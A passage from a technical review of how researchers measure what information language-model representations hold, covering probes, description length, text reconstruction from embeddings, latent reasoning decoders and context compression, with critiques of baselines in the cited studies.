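Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that description length adds anything when data are plentiful. For a simple model with p weights and n examples, a standard approximation is that describing the model takes (p/2) log₂ n bits, whatever the representation. For a linear probe with 46,080 weights and the 950,000 words that Voita and Titov used, this would be 458 kilobits. But Voita and Titov needed only 85 kilobits to send the labels and a much larger probe together, so the approximation evidently doesn't describe their probes. Description length is still used, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models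 with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the variational and online codes the two standard methods for deep networks.

### How the amount of data changes the ranking

Description length also has a weakness, since it depends on how many labels there are to send. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain this with a curve of a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing score is the height of the curve at one point. Mutual information corresponds to its height with unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful probe. Description length is the area under the curve up to the number of examples available. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking can depend on how many examples the researcher uses.

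Their theoretical example extends XOR to many bits. The input is a string of d bits, and the label shows whether a fixed but unknown selection of them contains an odd number of 1s. The example compares two representations, a noisy copy of the label and the raw string. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, a probe trained on it can reach 90% accuracy almost at once but will never improve. With the raw string, a probe that can solve systems of equations learns little until it has about d suitable examples, and then it can identify the selection and make no errors, so which representation is better depends on the amount of data.

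Real encoders show the same reversal. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 labelled images, a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, had the lowest loss at 0.70 nats, compared with 0.88 for a network trained on photographs and 1.54 for the raw pixels. With 31,936 images, the autoencoder had the highest loss at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the photograph network and 0.10 for the pixels.

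For parts of speech in ELMo, they found:

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, 461 examples (nats) | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Description length, 474,838 examples (nats) | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 nats | more than 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest description with 461 examples and the longest with 474,838. The last row gives one of the two measures that Whitney and colleagues propose instead. The researcher first chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. The "ε sample complexity" is the number of examples the probe needs to reach it. "Surplus description length" adds up only the loss above ε:

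surplus = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. Once the loss reaches ε and stays below it, further data add nothing. If it never gets there, the measure reports only a minimum. With 461 examples, no layer had reached 0.1 nats, so the method would have declined to pick a winner.

The choice of ε can also change the ranking. With a tolerance of 0.7 nats, the autoencoder would have ranked first in the digit comparison, because it reached that loss with 60 images and the others didn't. But choosing ε has the advantage that the researcher must state the standard openly instead of letting the size of the dataset set it.

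The artefact-only results have the same limitation. Zouhar and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their fusion models but reported artefact-only scores for only one amount. BERT-CLS beat BERT-Avg with 100,000 sentences, and plotting each one's score against the number of training sentences would show whether it also does so with fewer or more.

### What counts as linear?

A linear probe's result can also depend on how the researcher encodes the answer the probe must predict. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the language model Gemma 2 2B IT 800 sums such as "327+471=" and took its internal vectors at the equals sign. They used 70% of the sums to train probes to predict, from these vectors, the first digit the model would produce.

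Two probes predicted the digit using only weighted sums of the same vector. One treated the digit as a quantity, computed a single sum, ŷ = w · x + b, and rounded it to the nearest whole number. Its accuracy was low at every layer. The other, multi-class logistic regression, treated the digits as ten categories, computed a sum for each and chose the highest. It reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers.

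This is probably because the vectors for the ten digits lie roughly in a circle, as plots of the later layers suggested. Suppose they are evenly spaced, like the numbers on a clock with ten hours. A single weighted sum measures position along one straight line, and the digits don't fall in order from 0 to 9 along any line. But each digit has a direction that points at it, and the weighted sum for that direction is highest for that digit's vector, so ten weighted sums can identify all ten digits.

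Sun and colleagues also built a probe for this shape, which uses two weighted sums as coordinates on a plane and converts the angle into a digit. It did about as well as the logistic probe and a network with 512 hidden units. With only 240 test problems, differences of a point or two between the three could be due to chance.

The same probes could recover the first digit of the correct answer with over 90% accuracy, although the model's own answer was wrong in half the cases. This again raises the question of whether the probe reads the answer or computes it. Sun and colleagues therefore tested layer 5, where a nonlinear probe could recover each digit of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have found the answer there too, but they succeeded only in much later layers. This suggests that the model does at least part of the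 addition, but it isn't conclusive, because the format of a later layer might make the numbers easier for a probe to add. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer.

### Linear and nonlinear probes across 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared probes at every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, using text in six languages. The probes predicted either a word's lemma, which is its dictionary form, or its inflection. For "walked", the lemma is "walk" and the inflection is past tense.

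Their linear probe is a linear regression, like the one that failed at arithmetic, but it has a separate output for each category, like the logistic probe that succeeded. Their nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 64 units.

For inflection, both probes were 90% to 100% accurate at almost every layer in most languages, though accuracy was somewhat lower for Turkish. Selectivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. The hidden layer helped little or not at all, which is good evidence that weighted sums are enough to recover inflection.

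For lemmas, the linear probe's accuracy was 80% to 100% in the first layers and usually declined after that. In DeBERTa-v3-Large it fell from about 90% to 30%. Selectivity was close to zero in every language, and Li and Subramani conclude that lemma prediction relies on memorisation. But a lemma depends almost entirely on the word itself, just as a control label does, so the real and control tasks are nearly the same. Near-zero selectivity therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack information about lemmas.

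Li and Subramani also conclude that information about lemmas becomes increasingly nonlinear in later layers, but their evidence is inconsistent. In one passage, they report that the nonlinear probe is more accurate on lemmas and declines less in later layers, while in another they report that the linear probe beats it by 0.2 to 0.5 in every model family they compared across languages.

The design of the nonlinear probe makes either result hard to interpret. It has to distinguish thousands of lemmas using only 64 hidden units, while the linear probe connects every number in the vector directly to every lemma. The nonlinear probe therefore can't reproduce everything the linear probe computes, and it can do worse than the linear probe even where the information is encoded nonlinearly.

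## How does the choice of target change the answer?

A gain measures information about a particular target, so one vector has a separate score for each target. Suppose a text is one of eight equally likely texts. Four of them continue with "rain" and four with "snow", and the vector records only which four the text belongs to. The vector then has 1 bit of information about the next word, which is enough to predict it exactly. It also has 1 bit about which text it is, but identifying one text out of eight takes 3 bits, so two thirds of that information is missing. The vector has no information about a label that splits each group of four in half.

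The target can change unnoticed. This happened in a 2022 experiment in which the predictor was given a vector of the complete sentence, with nothing to indicate which word it should predict.

### The current word and the next word

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three transformers with the same design, data and starting weights. One predicted the next word, one filled in missing words as BERT does, and one translated English into German. At each layer, they estimated how much information each position's vector held about two targets, the input token at that position and the token the network had to predict.

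They collected the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the token. They used clusters because dividing each number's range into bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had done, was impractical for vectors of 512 numbers.

In the next-word model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. In the gap-filling model, information about the input token fell, then recovered in the top two layers, where the network must predict the token. The translation encoder lost little of this information, presumably because the word's identity helps the decoder translate it.

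The recovery is possible because a single position can receive information from other positions through attention. The rule that processing can't add information applies to a layer as a whole.

Voita and colleagues found the same patterns with two language pairs, several training set sizes and different starting weights. But their estimates are coarse because vectors in the same cluster count as identical. As with soft entropy, a falling estimate may therefore mean that the vectors of different tokens are less clearly separated, not that the information is lost.

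The best layer for predicting a label also depends on what the network was trained to do. Voita and colleagues cite a study by Blevins and others in which predictions of phrase structure from a language model's vectors improved up to a certain layer and then got worse. Predictions from a translation encoder's vectors kept improving up to the top layer.

### Words further ahead

A vector can be perfect for predicting the next word and still be poor for predicting the rest of the text. Write h for the vector after t tokens. A vector that preserves everything relevant to the next word satisfies

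p(xₜ₊₁ | h) = p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

and one that preserves everything relevant to the whole continuation satisfies

p(xₜ₊₁ … xₙ | h) = p(xₜ₊₁ … xₙ | x₁ … xₜ)

If a story about a girl called Lily has reached the words "She walked to", the next word is probably "the" whatever her name is, so a vector can be ideal for predicting the next word without storing her name. The continuation may mention her by name again, so a vector that is ideal for predicting the continuation must store it. The vector needs the exact wording of earlier sentences only when the target is the input itself.

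Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, call a vector that is ideal for the whole continuation a "belief state". Ordinary next-word training doesn't guarantee one, because a transformer can use attention to look up the name later at its original position instead of storing it in the current vector. They therefore add a training task called NextLat, in which a small network must predict the transformer's next vector from its current vector and the next token. They prove that if a model does both this task and next-word prediction perfectly, its vectors are belief states.

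The NextLat paper tested how far ahead the vectors were informative by training small transformers on 2.7 million synthetic children's stories with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. It then froze each model and trained a separate linear probe on its vectors for each distance from 1 to 20 tokens ahead, using an ordinary next-word model as the comparison. Models trained to predict several future tokens at once had a higher loss than the ordinary model on the next token, and their results worsened sharply with distance. NextLat's vectors matched the ordinary model on the next token and had the lowest loss at long distances, up to 20 tokens ahead.

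Part of the poor next-token result may come from where Teoh and colleagues probed the networks. In one of the multi-token designs, they probed the shared layers, before the network branches into a separate head for each future token. The next-token head processes that vector further, in ways a linear probe can't. But even without a probe, the ordinary model predicts the next token slightly better. Among larger models with 1.3 billion parameters, the ordinary one had a perplexity of 10.52 on educational web text. A multi-token version had 11.00, which is 0.06 bits worse, and the corresponding NextLat model had 10.88, which is 0.05 bits worse.

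How far ahead a probe can predict also depends on the text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three large language models from different families. On general text, a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better at any layer than a guess from word frequencies. But in rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break predicted that word far better than the general-text probes predicted a token at the same distance. They also did better than probes at later positions, closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest difference in accuracy between probes at the line break and probes at the first token of the second line grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

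The null result on general text is weak evidence, since the training data came from only 1,000 sequences. The positive result is hard to interpret because, as Ma and Rui point out, the vector at the line break may simply have collected the last word of the first line through attention. A probe that can read "fright" there has a good chance of predicting "night", even if the vector stores only the earlier word.

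*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also reports a rapid decline with distance, in a model with 0.3 billion parameters trained on strings from an artificial grammar. A summary of the prefix soon shared little information with the model's later vectors as the distance grew.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, chose a larger target, the next paragraph. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's internal vectors at the break between two paragraphs and tried to recover what the model wrote next. One method trained a linear map from these vectors into the vector space of a text autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore text, and used the autoencoder's decoder to produce the words. The other method, which needed no training, inserted the vectors into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let the copy continue writing.

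Each result's score was the cosine similarity between embeddings of the recovered and original paragraphs. The linear map scored 0.55 and the blank-prompt copy 0.43. A model given no information scored 0.20, one given the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and one given all the preceding text scored 0.82. By this measure, the vectors at the break are about as informative about the paragraph as its first five tokens.

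Whether the linear map or the blank-prompt copy did better depended on the kind of similarity measured. The linear map produced a paragraph in at least a related field 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the copy. When the standard was shared details with some supporting facts, the copy succeeded 15% of the time and the linear map 3%.

### Rebuilding the whole input

The most demanding target is every token of the text. Badger used it in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* to test whether a single vector could replace a passage in a later model's input, which would save a lot of computation. The later model might need any part of the passage, so the vector has to preserve nearly all of it.

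Badger trained an encoder, froze it and kept only its last-layer vector for the last token of a 512-token text. A linear map turned this vector into 512 inputs for a decoder, usually of the same size and design as the encoder. The decoder had to predict all 512 tokens without receiving any of them as input. Badger trained both networks on educational web pages, tokenized with a vocabulary of about 8,000 subwords.

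Some encoders had learned to predict the next token, some were autoencoders, each trained together with its own decoder, and others were untrained. Badger also trained some encoders further for retrieval, the task of matching a query to a relevant text. Each kind of encoder came as a transformer with vectors of 512 numbers and as a "masked mixer" with vectors of 1,024. A masked mixer combines positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention.

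The study reports the share of tokens recovered and an "entropy ratio":

Hᵣ = 1 − (decoder's loss / loss of a uniform guess)

A uniform guess over this vocabulary has a loss of 9.03 nats, so the ratio is 0 for a decoder that does no better and 1 for a perfect one. The last column below, which isn't in the study, is the loss with an untrained encoder of the same design minus each loss.

| Encoder | Loss (nats per token) | Entropy ratio | Tokens recovered | Improvement on untrained (nats) |
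|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 6.643 | 0.264 | 4.67% | 0 |
| Transformer, next token | 6.214 | 0.31 | 5.01% | 0.43 |
| Transformer, next token, then retrieval | 6.380 | 0.29 | 5.29% | 0.26 |
| Transformer, autoencoder | 2.935 | 0.675 | 33.5% | 3.71 |
| Mixer, untrained | 5.937 | 0.343 | 4.67% | 0 |
| Mixer, next token | 5.815 | 0.356 | 5.48% | 0.12 |
| Mixer, next token, then retrieval | 5.594 | 0.381 | 5.45% | 0.34 |
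| Mixer, autoencoder | 0.435 | 0.952 | 76.96% | 5.50 |
| Mixer, autoencoder, then retrieval | 5.64 | 0.375 | 5.46% | 0.30 |

The study prints a ratio of 0.624 for the transformer autoencoder, but its loss gives 0.675.

Next-token training raised the share of recovered tokens by less than one percentage point, or two to four tokens out of 512. A mixer autoencoder's vector of the same length let the decoder recover 77% of the tokens, so vector size wasn't the obstacle. Retrieval training then removed almost all of the autoencoder's advantage, reducing recovery to 5.46%.

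The autoencoders also show how much the method misses. A mixer autoencoder that kept its original decoder recovered 91.84% of the tokens, while a new decoder trained on the frozen encoder recovered 76.96%. The new decoder therefore missed some information that was certainly there. It may miss more in a next-token model, whose vectors were never trained to be easy for such a decoder to use. Badger limited the training of each decoder to about 24 hours on an H100 chip, so the results describe what a decoder can learn to extract with that much computation.

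The autoencoders evidently rely on the regularities of language to fit a text into the vector, rather than simply copying one token into each number. Their loss was far higher on random sequences of tokens than on real text, and autoencoders trained on random sequences learned nothing.

### An entropy ratio with the wrong zero

An untrained transformer has an entropy ratio of 0.264, but the decoder can get most or all of that score without the transformer's vector, so the score doesn't show that the vector holds a quarter of the text. With an empty input, the decoder could still learn the token frequencies, whose entropy reached 75% of the maximum in Erdogan and colleagues' measurements. That alone would give an entropy ratio of 0.25.

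The ratio also fails to make models with different vocabularies comparable, as it was intended to. Badger applied the same test to existing models. With 512 tokens, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a higher ratio than BERT large, 0.419 against 0.376, but a smaller share of recovered tokens, 5.30% against 5.96%. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and BERT's about 30,000. Most of the additional tokens are rare, so they make a uniform guess much worse but a sensible guess only slightly worse.

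An untrained encoder can replace the uniform guess as the baseline from which to subtract losses, but its vectors still carry information, because random weights produce different vectors for different texts. The table shows roughly how much this matters. A decoder that ignored its vector would have the same loss for both designs, because they use the same text and vocabulary. If both decoders learned at least the token frequencies, that loss can't be below 6.643 nats. The untrained mixer's loss was 5.937, so its random vector must have reduced the loss by at least 0.7 nats per token.

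A decoder given the next-token mixer's vector gains at least 0.83 nats over one given an empty input. Only 0.12 nats of that gain is due to training, as measured by the improvement over an untrained mixer. A decoder trained on a constant vector would have measured the full gain directly, but the study doesn't report one.

### Starting from nothing or adding one token

Badger's decoder has to produce all the tokens at once. A decoder could instead receive the correct earlier tokens and predict only the next one. This is a different target, even though the correct tokens are the same.

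Suppose that a text is either "Buenos Aires" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability, and the vector records which. If a reader must name each word without seeing the other, the vector saves 1 bit on each, for a total of 2 bits. But the vector holds only 1 bit. If the reader sees the first word before predicting the second, the vector saves 1 bit on the first and nothing on the second, and the total is correct. This is an instance of a general rule:

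I(X; R) = Σᵢ I(xᵢ; R | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

When the predictor is also given the earlier tokens, the savings add up to the information about the whole text. Without them, the sum can be too high, as here, or too low. It is too low, for instance, when a vector records only whether two random bits match. The vector doesn't help predict either bit alone, but given the first bit, it reveals the second.

In the results for next-token models, the transformer's improvement of 0.43 nats per token adds up to about 317 bits over 512 tokens, but training may have added less information than that to the vector. If the vector reveals only that the text is about football, this raises the probability of "goal" and "match" wherever they occur, and the total counts the same fact each time.

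Badger tested both kinds of target on "memory models", in which an encoder turns each chunk of 256 tokens into one vector and a decoder takes the vectors and any tokens not yet encoded as input. In the copy task, the second half of the input repeats the first, and the decoder predicts each repeated token after seeing the ones before it. In the blank copy task, the decoder must predict the repeated tokens from the vectors alone.

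A model trained only on next-token prediction got 43.15% of tokens right on ordinary text and 43.65% on copied text, so the vectors barely helped it copy. A model trained on both next-token prediction and copying got 86.1% right on copied text and 42.07% on ordinary text. When the training used blank copying instead, the model got 50.6% of the copied tokens right.

The scores for ordinary and blank copying start from different baselines, so they don't directly show how much harder blank copying is. Without the vectors, a decoder that sees the earlier tokens still gets about 42% right, while one that doesn't gets about 5%. When the entropy ratios are converted back into losses, the vectors saved more nats in blank copying, about 4.4 of the 6.6 nats of uncertainty per token, compared with about 2.5 of 2.9 in ordinary copying. This is partly because blank copying also gives the vectors credit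 for information the earlier tokens would have revealed.

### Recovering short texts exactly

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their method, Vec2Text, exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages, each from a single vector produced by GTR-base, an encoder trained for retrieval.

Vec2Text starts with a network that guesses the text from its vector. It runs the guess through the encoder that produced the vector and compares the result with the original. A second network receives both vectors, their difference and the guessed text, and outputs a corrected guess. The comparison and correction repeat for up to 50 rounds. The most accurate version also generates several candidates in each round and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the original. In one example, the first guess got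 an artist's name right but the birth date and town wrong, and the fourth guess matched the text exactly.

Text length made a large difference. With embeddings from OpenAI, the method recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the published networks and confirmed the main results, recovering 94.0% of the Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token texts. They also found that a network trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered just 4.8% of the 32-token ones, so some of the effect of length comes from how the network was trained rather than from the vector.

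Badger's results for existing models also fall steeply with length:

| Tokens recovered from a text of | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 5.96% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.30% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.62% | 5.61% |
| BERT large, mathematical text | 72.3% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 9.6% |

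Much of the fall happens because the same few tokens are a smaller share of a longer text. If a decoder gets 4.67% of tokens right without useful information, as it does with an untrained encoder, then Qwen's vector adds about 5 correct tokens at every length, and on general web text the other two models add between 3 and 7. These counts are rough because each model has its own vocabulary, and because changing the assumed score by one percentage point shifts the result for 512 tokens by about 5 tokens.

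The length and variety of the text matter because both increase the amount of information to recover. If a good language model needs 3 bits per token to encode a certain kind of text, 32 tokens take 96 bits and 512 take 1,536. More repetitive text takes fewer bits, which is probably why BERT's vectors allowed much better recovery of mathematical pages.

Vec2Text shows the same effect. The network that recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages recovered only 26% of clinical notes cut to the same 32 tokens. It had never trained on such notes, which may also have contributed to the drop. Seputis and colleagues tried passwords, which have few regularities to exploit. The network trained on longer texts recovered 36% of the easy passwords but 4% of the hard ones, which averaged only 11 tokens.

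Badger's decoder recovered only about 40% of the tokens even from 16-token texts, so length and variety don't explain the whole difference. Unlike Badger's decoder, Vec2Text can check its guesses against the encoder. Its initial guess, made in a single pass as Badger's decoder does, was never exactly right. In a separate comparison without the search over several candidates, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of texts with these checks and 4.2% without them.

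The measures differ too. The initial guesses scored 67 out of 100 for containing the right tokens in any order, whereas Badger counts a token only in its correct position. The encoders also had different training, and no study has yet applied both methods to the same vectors.

### Steps of hidden reasoning

Some recent language models reason in vectors instead of words, a method called latent chain of thought. People can't read these vectors directly, so researchers test whether a decoder can turn each one into the corresponding step of a written solution.

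Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, did this with the small language model GPT-2, trained on school mathematics problems. In one of them, 30% of a company's 600 employees get a promotion, and the first written step is 600 × 30 / 100 = 180. The researchers froze the trained model, took the vector that corresponds to a step, and trained a second GPT-2 to write out the step from it. The reader also received the step's earlier tokens. To check that the results didn't depend on this reader, they repeated the test with two smaller ones:

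| How the model was trained | Loss, two-layer network (nats per token) | Loss, small transformer (nats per token) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, plus a decoder that rebuilds each step | 1.310 | 0.375 | 34.9–39.1% |
| Written steps | 1.755 | 0.722 | 31.2% |
| Final answer, plus a decoder that rebuilds each step | 1.806 | 0.775 | 18.2% |
| Final answer only | 1.861 | 0.824 | 18.3% |
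| Final answer, plus matching the step's average word vector | 2.145 | 1.049 | 13.1% |
| Written steps, plus matching the step's average word vector | 2.194 | 1.097 | 23.2% |

The six models rank in the same order with both readers, although the two readers' losses are far apart. Chen and colleagues also compared two methods on logic puzzles and found the same order. The model trained on written steps had a loss of 0.434 and solved 97.4% of the puzzles, while the model trained only on answers had a loss of 0.546 and solved 78.6%.

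They conclude that a model's accuracy depends on how much information about the steps its vectors preserve. The mathematics results support this only loosely, since the model in the last row has the highest loss but solved more problems than the three models above it. The model in the first row also had an advantage, because its training included the task that the reader performs.

The losses alone don't show how much information the vectors contain, because there is no null baseline and the reader may be able to predict some tokens without the vector. For example, once it has seen "600 × 30 / 100 =", it may be able to calculate 180 by itself. But a reader can always ignore its vector, so a well-trained transformer reader with an empty input should have a loss of at least 1.097, the worst in its column. The best vectors therefore probably have a gain of at least 0.72 nats per token.

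A model could be reasoning and still show a low gain on this target. Its vectors might encode a different route to the answer from the one in the written solution, and the reader would get no credit for recovering that route.

### Matching the target to the question

The baseline has to match the target as well. It should give the reader everything that the real test does, apart from the vector.

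| Question | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the vector help to predict text? | The next word | The same reader with a constant vector |
| Does the vector anticipate a later word? | The word at a fixed distance, in text that constrains it | A reader that sees the earlier words responsible for the constraint |
| Could the vector replace the text in a later model's input? | Every token of the text, with the earlier ones given | The same decoder without the vector |
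| Could an attacker recover private text? | The private part of the text, with repeated queries to the encoder allowed | What the attacker could guess without the vector |
| Does the vector distinguish a grammatical property? | A label | A constant vector, and a control task to detect memorisation |
| Does a hidden vector correspond to a written reasoning step? | The written step | The same decoder with the step's earlier tokens and a constant vector |

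For privacy in particular, the whole text can be too strict a target. When Morris and colleagues applied Vec2Text to clinical notes, it made errors in about three quarters of them but recovered 89% of the patients' full names.

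## How much of the score comes from the reader?

A reader can achieve a low loss while getting little from the representation. The reader can rely on what it learned about language during training, and some readers can also use part of the text they have to predict, which they receive as input. A reader can also score badly on a representation that contains all the information needed to predict the text.

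### Three sources of success

Suppose a reader has to predict the last word of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Word frequencies alone make "Paris" more likely than "parsnip". If the reader also receives the first five words, "Paris" is almost certain. A vector that stores the whole sentence also identifies the word, but the first five words have already removed most of the uncertainty.

Unlike the artefact-only model of 2022, a reader that generates text word by word receives the earlier words as input. When it writes freely, these are the words it has already produced. During scoring, researchers usually replace them with the correct words, a practice known as teacher forcing, so that one early mistake doesn't spoil everything after it. With an empty vector, a reader scored this way is just a language model, and it can reach a low loss on ordinary text.

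The following figures are invented, but they show how the three sources add up for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens:

| What the predictor has | Loss (nats per token) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a uniform guess) | 11.8 | |
| Token frequencies | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| The correct earlier tokens as well | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| The vector as well | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Compared with a uniform guess, the reader has removed three quarters of the uncertainty. The vector accounts for only 0.5 of those 8.8 nats.

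If a reader receives the earlier words as well as the vectors, its null baseline must receive those words too and be trained separately. Blanking a trained reader's vectors only at test time gives it unfamiliar input, which may raise its loss and make the measured gain from the vectors too large.

### A test on compressed contexts

Context compression replaces a long text with a shorter series of vectors, so that a language model has less to process. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that turn a passage of 512 tokens into 128 vectors. ICAE adds 128 special tokens to the passage and takes a fine-tuned language model's last-layer vectors at their positions. 500x also adds special tokens but passes on their keys and values, the intermediate results that attention uses. ComprExIT, the new method, keeps the language model frozen. It mixes each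 token's vectors from all layers and distributes the results over the 128 output vectors.

ComprExIT had the highest F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, when Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from the vectors. But this might only mean that its vectors suited that decoder better. Ye and colleagues therefore froze the compressors and trained a new decoder for each, starting from random weights. Each new decoder had 158 million parameters and was trained for 10,000 steps to reproduce the passage from the vectors.

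| Method | F1, original decoder | Loss, new decoder (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | 65.92 | 4.294 | 1.4% |
| 500x | 64.46 | 4.176 | 1.5% |
| ComprExIT | 72.88 | 0.639 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the loss. The new decoder did far better with ComprExIT's vectors, which supports Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the method's advantage doesn't come only from suiting the original decoder.

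ICAE and 500x did not necessarily lose most of the passage. Llama averaged an F1 of 23.32 without any passage, and a version tuned with the full passage averaged 73.35. ICAE's 65.92 is close to the upper figure, so its vectors evidently contain most of what the questions require. Answering the questions takes a few facts, while reproducing a passage takes every word, so the compressor may have kept the facts and lost the wording.

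The new decoder may also have failed to extract information that the vectors contained. It had to learn both English and the meaning of the vectors in 10,000 steps, whereas Llama had already learned English and each compressor had trained on a billion tokens to produce vectors that Llama could use. ComprExIT's vectors may simply be easier for a new decoder to learn. Each draws mainly on a stretch of neighbouring tokens, and the method gives considerable weight to early layers, where individual words are probably easier to recover.

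The result for 500x has another problem. The new decoder received 500x's last-layer vectors instead of its keys and values. A transformer computes each layer's keys and values from that layer's input, so the last layer's output never reaches the decoder that 500x normally uses. 500x's training therefore did not require that output to be informative.

Ye and colleagues don't report the loss of a decoder trained with an empty prefix, and this missing baseline matters most for the two high losses. They report only the loss of a uniform guess, 11.76 nats, and use it to calculate an entropy ratio of 0.635 for ICAE. Their test mostly follows Badger's, but their decoder also receives the correct earlier tokens. ICAE's loss of 4.294 nats is a perplexity of 73, which a small language model might reach after brief training without any vectors. ICAE's vectors may therefore have contributed a lot to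 the decoder's predictions or nothing at all.

ComprExIT's result depends much less on the baseline. If training went well, a decoder with an empty prefix would do no better than the one with ICAE's vectors, so ComprExIT's gain should be at least 3.65 nats per token. The 0.12-nat difference between ICAE and 500x could be noise, since the paper has no error bars.

The question-answering scores also need a baseline, because Llama can already answer many of the questions. With no passage, its F1 was 52.06 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but 17.21 on SQuAD, whose questions are about particular paragraphs. With ICAE's vectors, the scores rose to 74.13 and 62.53. The improvement is about twice as large on SQuAD, even though the final score is lower. Part of both improvements may come from training on question answering, because the model tested without a passage had no such training.

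### Topics recovered, exact words missed

*ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) tested readers on vectors from which another decoder could recover the text. The encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers after each token. Starting from the newest vector, a decoder reproduces the tokens in reverse order until it makes a mistake. The tokens it got right form a chunk, the system keeps one vector for that chunk, and the process starts again where the decoder failed. In the tests below, chunks averaged 7.5 to 10.2 tokens.

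Li then trained two language models, Pythia with 410 million parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, to continue a text from its chunk vectors. As a control, each reader also received the vectors of a different text. The last two columns show the scores of an ordinary copy of the same model on the original text and on text rebuilt by the system's own decoder.

| Test | Reader | Right vectors | Another text's vectors | Original text | Rebuilt text |
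|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, four options | Pythia | 52.5% | 26.4% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| | Llama | 74.3% | 24.5% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Last word of a passage | Pythia | 5.1% | 1.8% | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| | Llama | 10.0% | 5.5% | 75.8% | 72.5% |
| | Llama, trained on this test | 20.1% | 6.2% | 75.8% | 72.5% |
| Questions about ten documents | Llama | 17% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| | Llama, trained on this test | 30% | 23% | 36% | 33% |

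Both readers identified topics about as well from the vectors as from the text. The Llama reader identified only 10.0% of last words correctly, although 72.5% could be identified from the rebuilt text, so the reader is probably responsible for most of the failure. Training it on the test doubled its score without changing the vectors. The comparison with the rebuilt text isn't exact, because that text came from vectors computed for each chunk separately, while the reader's vectors also reflected the text before the chunk.

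Llama answered the questions as well with vectors from the wrong documents as with vectors from the right ones. Its correct answers presumably came from its own knowledge or from guessing. Training on the test raised its score to 30%, compared with 23% for the control, but with only 100 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

The control, which uses the wrong vectors, also affects how to interpret the last-word scores. Moving from Pythia to Llama doubled the score, but the control score rose too, so the margin between them grew only from 3.3 to 4.5 points. With coarser chunks of 17.4 tokens, Llama's score rose to 15.4%, but the control reached 13.5%, and the margin shrank to 1.9 points.

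Fluent output from the reader is not evidence that the representation stores the content. The Llama reader often got the content wrong, yet its continuations had a perplexity of 11.78 under a separate language model, slightly better than the 11.95 for the human originals.

### Readers that answer in words

A pretrained language model can serve as a reader that describes a vector in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several language models as "oracles" that answer questions about the original model's activations, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The method adds the activations to the oracle's own vectors at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The training used about a million examples, in which the oracle had to answer questions about the original model's instructions, make simple classifications, or predict up to 20 tokens before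 or after the point where the activations came from.

This kind of reader can answer correctly in two ways that have little to do with the model under study. It may recover the nearby text from the activations (text inversion) and answer from that text. It may also answer from what it learned in its own pretraining.

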